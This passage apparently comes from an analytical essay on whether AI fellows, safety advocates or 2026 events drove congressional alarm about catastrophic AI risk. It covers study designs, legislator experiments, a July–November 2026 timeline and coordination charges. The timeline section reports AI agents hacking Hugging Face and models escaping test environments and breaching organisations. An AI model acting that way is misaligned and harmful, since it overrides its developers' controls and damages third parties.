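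In Heinrich's office, a researcher could measure the effect of the first AI fellow alone between summer 2022, when that fellow arrived, and October 2023, when the partly company-funded fellow arrived. In Rounds's office, the equivalent period lasted a few months at most. Once both fellows had arrived, a researcher could measure only their combined effect.

Offices without an AI fellow may have other outside help. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists sponsors that include societies of chemists, nutritionists and child psychiatrists. Researchers who combine sources without checking for duplicates could also count one fellow twice. Wagstaff (2026) says in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* that she was AI adviser to Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024. AAAS placed an AI fellow, who may well have been Wagstaff, with Kelly in October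 2023.

Official records may not show who funded a fellow. POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* reports that the House does not track who pays outside fellows, and POGO found that some Senate forms omit the source of pay.

Suppose that, in the invented example, each AI fellow has an effect of 1.0. If four of the 88 comparison offices had AI fellows the researcher didn't know about, the estimate would fall by only about 0.05. If three of the 12 known fellows worked on biotechnology and had no effect on AI statements, it would fall by 0.25. A researcher should therefore spend more time finding out what the known fellows did than looking for unknown ones.

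The largest gap in the data is company meetings, because lobbying disclosures do not show which members Sam Altman met. If he mostly met members who were already interested in AI, and those members also took fellows, the comparison would credit the fellows with some of his influence. But if a fellow arranged the meeting, its effects are partly the fellow's doing, and the researcher should not remove them from the estimate.

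Fellows might also weaken the companies' influence. The people Shorr interviewed thought fellows were especially useful in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, because they could tell when someone was misrepresenting the technology. Staff in an office with a fellow could therefore be less persuaded by a company briefing than staff in an office without one, whether the company was warning of danger or playing it down.

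### Finding better comparisons

One check is to compare trends in the two groups of offices before the fellows arrived. Suppose that in the previous year, offices that later took fellows had gone from 0.6 to 1.0 statements, while the others had gone from 0.4 to 0.5. The gap between them was already growing by 0.3 a year. If it would have kept growing at that rate, and the study covers one year, 0.3 of the estimated effect of 1.0 would have occurred without the fellows.

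This check is weaker for 2023 than it would be for most subjects. Few members mentioned catastrophic AI risk before ChatGPT, so the earlier figures would be close to zero for almost every office. Two offices that were silent in 2022 could still have reacted very differently to ChatGPT, even if neither had a funded fellow.

Offices that wanted a fellow and did not get one make a better comparison than Congress as a whole. Horizon and TechCongress presumably know which offices made offers and which ones each fellow turned down. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, uses a similar method to compare fellows with finalists who were not selected in four federal, state and local government fellowships. It is studying careers rather than policy, but the same logic applies to host offices. The comparison would still be imperfect if fellows turned offices down for seeming less interested in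 AI. It would be fairer where a fellow chose for a reason unrelated to AI, such as being from the senator's state.

Offices with TechCongress fellows offer another comparison. These fellows also bring technical knowledge and free labour, but their programme does not recruit for an interest in AI's long-term effects. TechCongress has placed 123 fellows in ten years and hoped to add 20 in 2026. It highlights a 2021 fellow's work on algorithmic accountability for Wyden and a 2022 fellow's work on data privacy for a House committee. In the invented example, if offices with TechCongress fellows had risen by 1.5 statements, half of the effect of 1.0 would come from having a technical fellow of any kind and half from something particular to the network's fellows. However, the two programmes are not completely separate, since Horizon has given money to the TechCongress Foundation.

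Fellows arrive and leave at different times, which helps the researcher separate their influence from that of news events. If alarm rises after each arrival, whether in February or July, one news event is unlikely to explain all the rises. The researcher should compare each new host with offices still waiting for a fellow, not with offices where a fellow has worked for a year and may still be changing minds. She should also allow time for an effect to appear. Shorr found that fellows could take on significant responsibilities within about two months, though some were only starting to work at their best after a year.

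Fellows' departures are less informative. The offices of Wyden and Brian Schatz hired their TechCongress fellows permanently, and a senator who has learned to worry about AI will still worry after the fellow leaves. An abrupt loss of staff that no office chose is more useful, but it is rare and has not happened with AI fellows. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes a study of one such case, the 1995 abolition of the staffed organisations that supported groups of House members. The study estimated the effect on those organisations' former leaders.

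### Experiments on legislators

Random assignment avoids the selection problem because chance decides who receives the advice. Schiff and Schiff (2023) used it to study AI policy in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received only background about the think tank. Others received expert information about AI or a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. The researchers then recorded who clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar.

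Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, compared with the background email. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices would have responded to the background email, about 64 would have responded to expert information. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about economic and technological competition.

The experiment is good evidence that an outside group could draw legislators' attention to AI a year before the public was talking about it. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to respond. That fits Haas's theory that experts have the most influence over officials who have not yet settled their views. But a legislator can click on a link out of curiosity, and none of the reported messages was about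 extinction or loss of control. Nobody has run the same experiment with messages about catastrophic risk, although it would be cheap.

Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five similar trials on drug addiction, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails. The researchers had already identified the lawmakers who received them as champions of the issue, so the trials are better evidence about getting allies to read something than about winning over indifferent lawmakers.

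One difference between a fellow and an email is that the fellow is in the office every day. Repetition alone may not achieve much, though. In experiments, a college lobbyist sent research to state legislators in two successive years. Camp and colleagues found that legislators who received it in both years publicly supported his requests 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for those who never received it. The difference is too small to suggest that he put anyone off, but it doesn't suggest that persistence worked either.

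Who gives the advice seems to matter more. The staffer who briefed legislators on veterans' bills in one of these experiments had taken part in another, which Zelizer ran the year before. Camp and colleagues report that briefings in the earlier experiment raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points, on bills that nearly 10 percent of legislators cosponsored on average. That result makes the later estimate of 4.0 points more believable, though the later estimate by itself could have been due to chance.

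The two results may not fully apply to AI fellows, because the staffer worked for the legislature's own veterans' caucus. A member might treat a fellow's advice more like a lobbyist's if the member knows that the fellow's pay comes from a foundation concerned about AI risk.

### Research on congressional aides

Montgomery and Nyhan tested whether aides take their influence with them when they change jobs. They used House employment records from the seven Congresses between 1997 and 2011 to find pairs of members who had employed the same senior or policy aide. If aides influence their bosses, these pairs should behave more alike than their party, district and other characteristics would predict.

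Linked representatives voted slightly more alike. When the average ideology score of the members linked to a representative was one point higher, that representative's own score was about 0.028 points higher (95 percent interval 0.013 to 0.047). That result included policy aides, whose jobs are closest to a fellow's. Senior aides alone, such as chiefs of staff, had no detectable effect on voting. They did seem to affect how well members moved bills through the House (an estimate of 0.043), but that result was no longer clear once policy aides were included.

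These effects are small, partly because party and district explain most of how members vote. An aide could have more influence when the issue is AI, because neither party had a settled position on it in early 2023. But only 12 percent of the senior and policy aides had held such jobs for more than one member, and those who had may have been better at the work, or more committed to their party, than the rest.

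Montgomery and Nyhan checked for selection by repeating the test for votes with junior aides who had little say in policy. If like-minded people had just ended up working together, these aides should have linked similar members too. The estimate was close to zero, at 0.006, but its range of uncertainty included 0.028. They concluded that selection and influence probably both played a part.

For bills, they also tested aides who had not yet moved between the two offices. A similar check would work well for fellows. A fellow who arrived in 2026 could not have caused an office's alarm in 2023. If offices that took their first Horizon fellow in 2026 had become alarmed faster than other offices in 2023, Horizon's fellows were probably going to places that were already worried.

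### Studies of fellows and of changing minds

Shorr studied the fellows more closely than anyone else, but he had no offices without fellows to compare them with, and he was not trying to judge performance. His interviews are most useful for showing what fellows did. Seven of the ten fellows had worked on letters from members and six on hearings, but only two had worked on bills. One supervisor said a fellow "just made us so much faster". As Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory predicts, an office could therefore send more letters and ask more hearing questions as soon as a fellow arrived, even if the member's beliefs had not changed. Unscripted remarks would be a safer measure of those beliefs.

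Fellows may also make it easier for an office to understand technical arguments from any source. The Evidence & Policy blog's *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking* (2024) reports that the way scientists communicate was less of a barrier for science and engineering fellows. If that holds for AI, a fellow could make a senator more receptive to warnings from both developers and advocates.

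Recent surveys address related questions but not this one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on how different safety arguments shifted their views, but these experts were researchers and engineers, who know far more about AI than most officials do. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials but did not ask who or what had influenced them. They also could not rule out causes other than ChatGPT for the change between 2022 and 2023.

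Researchers have already run a trial in Congress that resembles the ideal test. It involved the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which connects researchers on child and family policy with congressional offices. According to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, a pilot with ten offices produced 79 requests for evidence, and a randomised trial followed. *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*, which describes a Texas version of the scheme, reports that the trial increased the use of research in child and family bills. This result concerns what bills contain, and the researchers did not work inside the offices as fellows do. Still, the trial shows that congressional offices will take part in an experiment about expert advice.

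When two offices want the same fellow and the fellow has no preference, Horizon could similarly toss a coin to choose between them. Assuming the same spread as in the invented example, the study would need about 63 offices that won the toss and 63 that lost it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of one statement a quarter. Those 63 placements would be about four times as many congressional placements as the Washington Examiner could find in 2025. Pooling Horizon's fellows with those of TechCongress and AAAS would reach the number sooner, but the study would then measure the influence of technical fellows in general, not of the ones the safety-advocacy network pays for.

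## Allowing for accidents, resignations and public opinion in 2026

Comparing offices removes the effect of anything that affects all of them equally, and such events may have caused most of the alarm in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, a researcher left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone, and more members of Congress began to treat AI as an urgent danger. Both advocates and developers can claim some credit for this change, and critics of the advocates say the advocates planned it.

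### The sequence from July to November

| Date in 2026 | Event | Main actors |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents did it | OpenAI |
| 23 July | Two AI safety bills in the House | Lieu; Obernolte and Trahan |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Developers' employees, two nonprofits |
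| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its models | Anthropic |
| 10 August | Letter asking for House hearings | Casar, Ramirez and others |
| 3 September | Plan to ban superintelligence | Sanders and Casar |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon's resignation | A researcher at Anthropic |
| 12 September | Essay calling for slower development | Dario Amodei |
| 23 September | Text of the superintelligence ban | Sanders and Casar |
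| Late September or early October | Senate hearing on "rogue AI" | Senators, safety researchers |
| 3 November | Midterm elections | Voters |

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates of the attack. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, publicly disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI did, so OpenAI did not raise the subject unprompted.

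Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced their bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the hack. Two days is too short to alarm a member, brief him and write a bill, but Lieu was already worried and Obernolte already had his June draft. The hack gave them a reason to act that week.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, dates the employees' letter to 28 July and counts 1,300 signatures from the leading American developers. It describes the letter as a call for government to slow AI development. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, a Greek report, gives a milder version. It says the signers wrote that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, which someone could want without wanting a slowdown yet.

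Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on Tuesday 8 September, and the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) covered it the next day. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that he had been at OpenAI until July, so he spent at most about ten weeks at Anthropic.

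Congress was away that week. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the warning "jolted awake" some lawmakers, but that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were already working on a safety bill. The Stanford Review counted 27 members of Congress, about 5 percent, who reposted Coxon's thread, though others may have read it and kept quiet.

### Members who were worried before July

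The hack cannot explain why some people were already alarmed before it happened. Bernie Sanders is the most important example. In May 2026, Nathalie Maréchal appeared on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, whose hosts think talk of extinction distracts from real harms. She said she had been asking around Washington why Sanders had turned to the subject, and nobody seemed to know, except that at some point he had become convinced. Since even well-connected critics could not find the cause, it probably isn't in the public record.

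A year earlier, at the June 2025 hearing where Jack Clark testified, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it's safe", as Transformer reported. Members who attended the April 2026 roundtable, three months before the hack, heard arguments for and against the risk of catastrophe. Mark Beall urged them to act on national security, while Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told them he did not think AI was "going to kill us", according to Rep. Min's office.

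### A book, a crowded meeting and a letter

Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is the best example of advocates influencing an official. Zvi, the commentator who had criticised Jack Clark's testimony, wrote that Casar's worry about extinction came directly from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Zvi thought this prepared Casar to react to the hack and the resignation.

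Casar's remedy, a ban on superintelligence, fits this account. The hack showed that AI agents could break into a company, which is an argument for better security, outside inspection or liability. It is a less obvious reason for a ban, because superintelligence does not exist yet. To justify the ban, Casar also needed an argument about what more capable systems would do, which the book makes at length.

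But Casar has given other reasons in public. Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* transcribes an interview in which he said he was worried because companies kept admitting that their models had escaped human control. WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026) reports that he cited a poll when asked on NPR about support for his bill. He may have talked about company admissions because they persuade voters better than a book does. A statement from him about superintelligence dated before 21 July would show that the hack did not give him the idea.

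Soares offers evidence that lawmakers wanted to hear about AI. He told New York magazine, in a passage Zvi quotes, that he used to struggle to get their attention. Then one representative agreed to a meeting, and about six members came through, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" It seemed to Soares that they were asking for the first time. This is his own account, and he had a book to promote. If it is accurate, the members were already anxious when they arrived, so something other than his briefings had frightened them. What he told them could still have affected what they feared and which remedy they chose.

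Two advocacy nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also gave the employees' letter what the Stanford Review quotes as "organizational support". This could mean anything from hosting a web page to drafting the text and recruiting signers. The nonprofits could not have supplied the authority the employees had from their jobs, but 1,300 people at rival companies would have found it hard to organise themselves in a week.

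The Senate hearing on rogue AI gave safety researchers another audience. The five witnesses Zvi lists included the president of METR and the head of Apollo Research, whose organisations test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts how AI might escape control. Senators choose witnesses, so the list is better evidence of whom they trusted than of who had persuaded them. An observer Zvi quotes thought the senators already knew the Hugging Face case in detail, and one senator asked whether to make it illegal for AI to build its own successors. The observer was delighted by the hearing, so he may have been generous to the senators.

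### Warnings from inside the companies

Developers supplied much of what alarmed officials that summer, often against their will. Rep. Greg Casar's office said the August letter that he and Delia Ramirez of Illinois sent to the House speaker followed announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. No think tank or fellow could have known of these incidents before the companies did. Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

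Senior staff at AI companies also signed the July letter, including Amodei, the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to Insider.gr. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. When Amodei published his essay four days later, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

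Ted Cruz provides the best evidence that such warnings reached an official whom advocates would have struggled to persuade. In 2024 he demanded that RAND explain its part in Biden's order. The day after Coxon resigned, Cruz went on television and called AI a "catastrophic risk". He said he had read the whole thread and recalled that Musk had told him the year before that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10 to 20 percent. Both people he credited had built AI. Cruz may prefer citing an engineer and a billionaire to citing a foundation he distrusts, but his criticism of RAND makes it unlikely that he was repeating its briefings.

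Casar also cited the companies when he argued for a federal AI agency. He said Altman and Amodei had signed statements comparing the danger with nuclear weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. He was probably referring to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which would be another case of an advocacy group's text reaching an official with AI developers' signatures on it.

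These warnings do not amount to a lobbying strategy. Coxon was attacking both of his employers. Casar complained that OpenAI and Anthropic had refused to give members information about the incidents, and his office published follow-up letters with a deadline of 15 September. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had that spring blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for a firebomb attack on Altman's house. Zvi adds that companies trying to frighten Congress would not discourage their employees from discussing extinction. He has a point, but a company might want its chief executive to talk about danger while its staff stay quiet.

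### Why the same warning spread further in 2026

Earlier resignations are a rough comparison. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and reached about a million people in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, according to Fortune (2026), although the Stanford Review found that his account was less than a week old and had no followers when he posted.

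All three men worked on AI and made a broadly similar complaint, so the argument alone cannot explain the difference. The hack is an obvious possible explanation, because by September readers had a recent example of AI agents doing something nobody had asked for. Coxon's bluntness about death probably helped, as did an interview in The Wall Street Journal. View counts are a poor measure of belief, and Fortune's figures cover different lengths of time.

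The letters Casar organised are better evidence that the incidents themselves moved officials. He and Doris Matsui led the letter to OpenAI, which 27 others signed, and 20 others signed his letter to Anthropic. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina signed both. In 2023 she had called existential risks distractions drawn from science fiction, so years of warnings had apparently not persuaded her. Her signatures show concern about security failures at AI companies, but not fear of extinction.

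Events alone, however, did not alarm everyone who followed the news. President Trump heard about the same incidents and called warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX" on 14 September. Eight days later he told the United Nations that America would encourage superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. What people already believed or wanted, including their attitude to regulation, must explain some of the difference in their reactions. Advocates had spent years trying to shape those beliefs, so events and advocacy may have combined to alarm officials.

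### Polls and the midterm elections

Members of Congress also had to consider voters. Casar cited Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, which found that about 70 percent of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence and 25 percent opposed it. The pollster David Shor found that 64 percent thought AI could well threaten humanity's survival, and 80 percent expected widespread job losses within ten years.

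It is easy to agree with a pollster, and most voters cared more about other issues. Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, even after its importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Zvi, who quotes these figures, places the surge around Coxon's resignation, so it came too late to explain the July bills. In September, members and voters were reacting to the same news. Worried members may also have felt freer to speak once voters were worried too, in which case the polls changed what officials said more than what they believed.

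Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. The Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result to high prices, the Iran war and concern about corruption. In the Associated Press' poll of voters, summarised in *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026), most people seemed to blame the administration for high costs. Wiblin, of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth largest cause of the backlash. He advocates stronger rules and doesn't explain how he ranked the causes.

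AI mattered in some races. Mint's *US midterm election results* reports that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio lost partly because of anger over data centres, and that the winning candidate for governor of Texas wanted a pause in building them. But someone who objects to a data centre next door may have no opinion about the risk of extinction from AI. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) also describes industry money going to both sides, so one cannot treat the result as voters' judgement of the companies.

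The election could not have caused alarm in September, although fear of the election might have. If the new members are more worried about AI than those they replace, the average member of Congress will be more worried in 2027 than in 2026, even if nobody has changed their mind. A researcher comparing the two years could mistake this turnover for persuasion.

### The charge of a coordinated campaign

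Critics of the safety-advocacy network say it planned the alarm. David Sacks had been making a version of this charge since autumn 2025, when *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his claim that a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned the public against AI. After the warnings of 2026, a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families", a gibe at their work on animal welfare. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that global health had received much more of the movement's money than AI for many years. Others in the movement said it has no leader and that its members interpret its values differently.

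These replies show that the movement is broader than AI, but not whether the part concerned with AI coordinates its work, which it can do without a leader.

Humans First, a conservative group, organised a letter in May 2026 in which more than 60 Trump allies asked him to have the government test and approve powerful AI models before release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accused effective altruists of inventing the group to reach Republicans who distrusted them. Sacks shared the accusation and repeated the article's description of Humans First as "a censorship power play". Musk called the information troubling.

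Part of the accusation is true. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated the organisation that became Humans First in January 2026, after talks with the conservative writer Joe Allen that began the previous summer. The Center also lent it money to start. The Dossier adds that Coefficient Giving has given the Center more than $12 million. A document quoted in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* claims that the movement hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover".

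But people can sincerely join a group whose founders are hidden. Steve Bannon, the best-known signatory, had been warning his listeners about AI and jobs for more than a year before the letter, and Allen had covered AI for his programme. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a meeting whose audience included AI engineers and neighbours worried about electricity prices. The Center seems to have given existing conservative critics an organisation, much as Hall and Deardorff would expect. If Humans First concealed that help from people it asked to sign, those people had reason to feel misled, whatever they thought of AI.

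The Stanford Review makes the broadest accusation, that effective altruists used the hack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation in a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. It points out that one of Guidelight's leaders has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015, that Encode's funders also support other safety groups, and that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the hack, have founders from the movement. It also lists marriages, former flatmates and previous jobs. Anthropic is listed high among the sources of donations to Lieu and Obernolte, although the Review does not show that the money affected either bill.

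Some of the Review's evidence about Coxon is harder to dismiss. The Wall Street Journal published his interview 18 minutes before he posted, so he had certainly planned the announcement. An Encode lawyer and Kokotajlo shared the post within 15 minutes, although the account had no followers. They may have looked for it after reading the Journal, but somebody may well have told them to expect it.

Telling a few friends about a resignation is common and very different from running a campaign that began in July. The Daily Wire also objected to how many outlets ran similar stories about Coxon. One of them was Fox News, which is not part of the safety-advocacy network, and news organisations often cover the same story without anybody arranging it.

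### What shared funders and friends can prove

AI safety is a small field with few large funders, so most of its groups would share donors and acquaintances even if they never coordinated. Suppose coordinated groups would share a funder with probability 0.95, and uncoordinated groups with probability 0.9. If the probability of coordination starts at 0.5, finding a shared funder raises it only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9), or about 0.51.

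The quick reposts are better evidence, but for the smaller claim that there was advance notice. If quick reposts had a probability of 0.8 with advance notice and 0.2 without it, they raise the probability of advance notice from 0.5 to 0.8. They are much weaker evidence that the same people also planned the employees' letter six weeks earlier.

Better records could settle most of this:

- **Drafts of the employees' letter.** A draft from before 21 July would mean that the organisers had planned to ask for a slowdown anyway and used the hack for timing. If the first draft came after that date, the hack probably prompted it.
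- **Messages before 8 September.** Emails between Coxon and advocacy groups would show who knew about his resignation, and whether anyone helped him write or promote the thread.
- **Grant agreements.** A grant for general running costs is weak evidence that the funder wanted a particular campaign. A grant for "Pacing the Frontier" would be strong evidence.
- **Members' diaries and staff emails.** These would show whether the network reached an office before it became alarmed.

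Only a court or a congressional committee could compel most of these people to hand over such records. OpenAI has already tried to obtain some. In 2025 it subpoenaed Encode and six other nonprofits as part of its legal fight with Musk, and its strategy chief said their shared opposition to the company's restructuring raised questions about funding and coordination, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Any records OpenAI obtained then would predate the hack.

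The first three kinds of record concern coordination, and only the last concerns effect. Advocates can coordinate perfectly without persuading anyone, and they also coordinate openly. On 15 September, for example, the Future of Life Institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The scheduled speakers included Sanders, Richard Blumenthal, Don Beyer, Bill Foster and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*. Several of them had been worried about AI for years, so the event probably gave them a platform rather than changing their minds.

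### Congress without the network

To judge how much the network mattered, one has to imagine Congress without it, and the answer depends on when it disappears.

If every safety-advocacy group had closed on 1 July 2026, most of the alarm would probably have remained. OpenAI's agents would still have attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face would still have disclosed the attack. Lieu would probably have introduced some bill, Casar would have had grounds to demand a hearing, and Coxon might well have resigned and given his interview. But the employees' letter would have been smaller or later, nobody from METR or Redwood would have investigated the hack, and worried members would have had fewer people to ask about it.

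If instead the network had never existed, Casar would not have read that book. Fewer people at AI companies might have believed the technology could kill everyone, since AFP reports that effective altruism has influenced safety researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere. Foster and Altman have their own histories of concern, so a geneticist at an effective altruism conference overstated the movement's influence by telling AFP that without its pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today. But without the network, the hack might have looked to most members like an ordinary security failure, and Coxon might have had no reason to resign.

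Existing lists could be used to compare the 27 members who reposted Coxon's thread with the 18 who had attended ControlAI's briefings by the spring. If attending made no difference and both groups were random samples of the 535 members, we would expect about 0.9 members to be in both (18 × 27 / 535). An overlap of five or six would suggest that the members ControlAI briefed were readier to react, but it would not show whether the briefing or their earlier interest was the reason.

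### Having a bill ready

Advocates may write a senator's bill even if they were not the ones who frightened the senator. Soares's visitors wanted to know what to do, as Mitt Romney had in 2023, and people with a prepared answer have an advantage when a frightened official asks.

The network had already prepared some of the policy responses. California's SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored, contained a shutdown rule like the one in Lieu's bill. The superintelligence ban resembles what ControlAI wants in Britain. But a kill switch is a fairly obvious response to agents that run out of control, so Lieu's staff could have thought of it themselves.

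Obernolte and Trahan's bill fits the theory badly. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes its nearly 300-page June draft as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, combined with a ban on many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft because of that ban, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft and thinks the groups made a mistake. So when the hack became public, one of the two bills that members had ready came from a draft that leading advocates had been trying to stop, though the advocates' earlier work in the states may have supplied some of the bill's contents.

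Wiblin, who wants Congress to do much more, says the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation built more support there than anything else. His view carries some weight because he could have credited his own side. He expects that overcoming Trump's veto will take another shock at least as large, and he urges people to draft legislation now so that it is ready by then. He also predicts that the slogan will be "ban superintelligence".

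If he is right, researchers can collect the evidence that is missing for July 2026. They could save the draft bills now in circulation, record what each member has said about catastrophic risk, and ask advocates and companies for dated lists of the offices they have briefed. After the next accident, they could compare the bills with the drafts and check whether the first offices to react were ones that advocates or companies had briefed.
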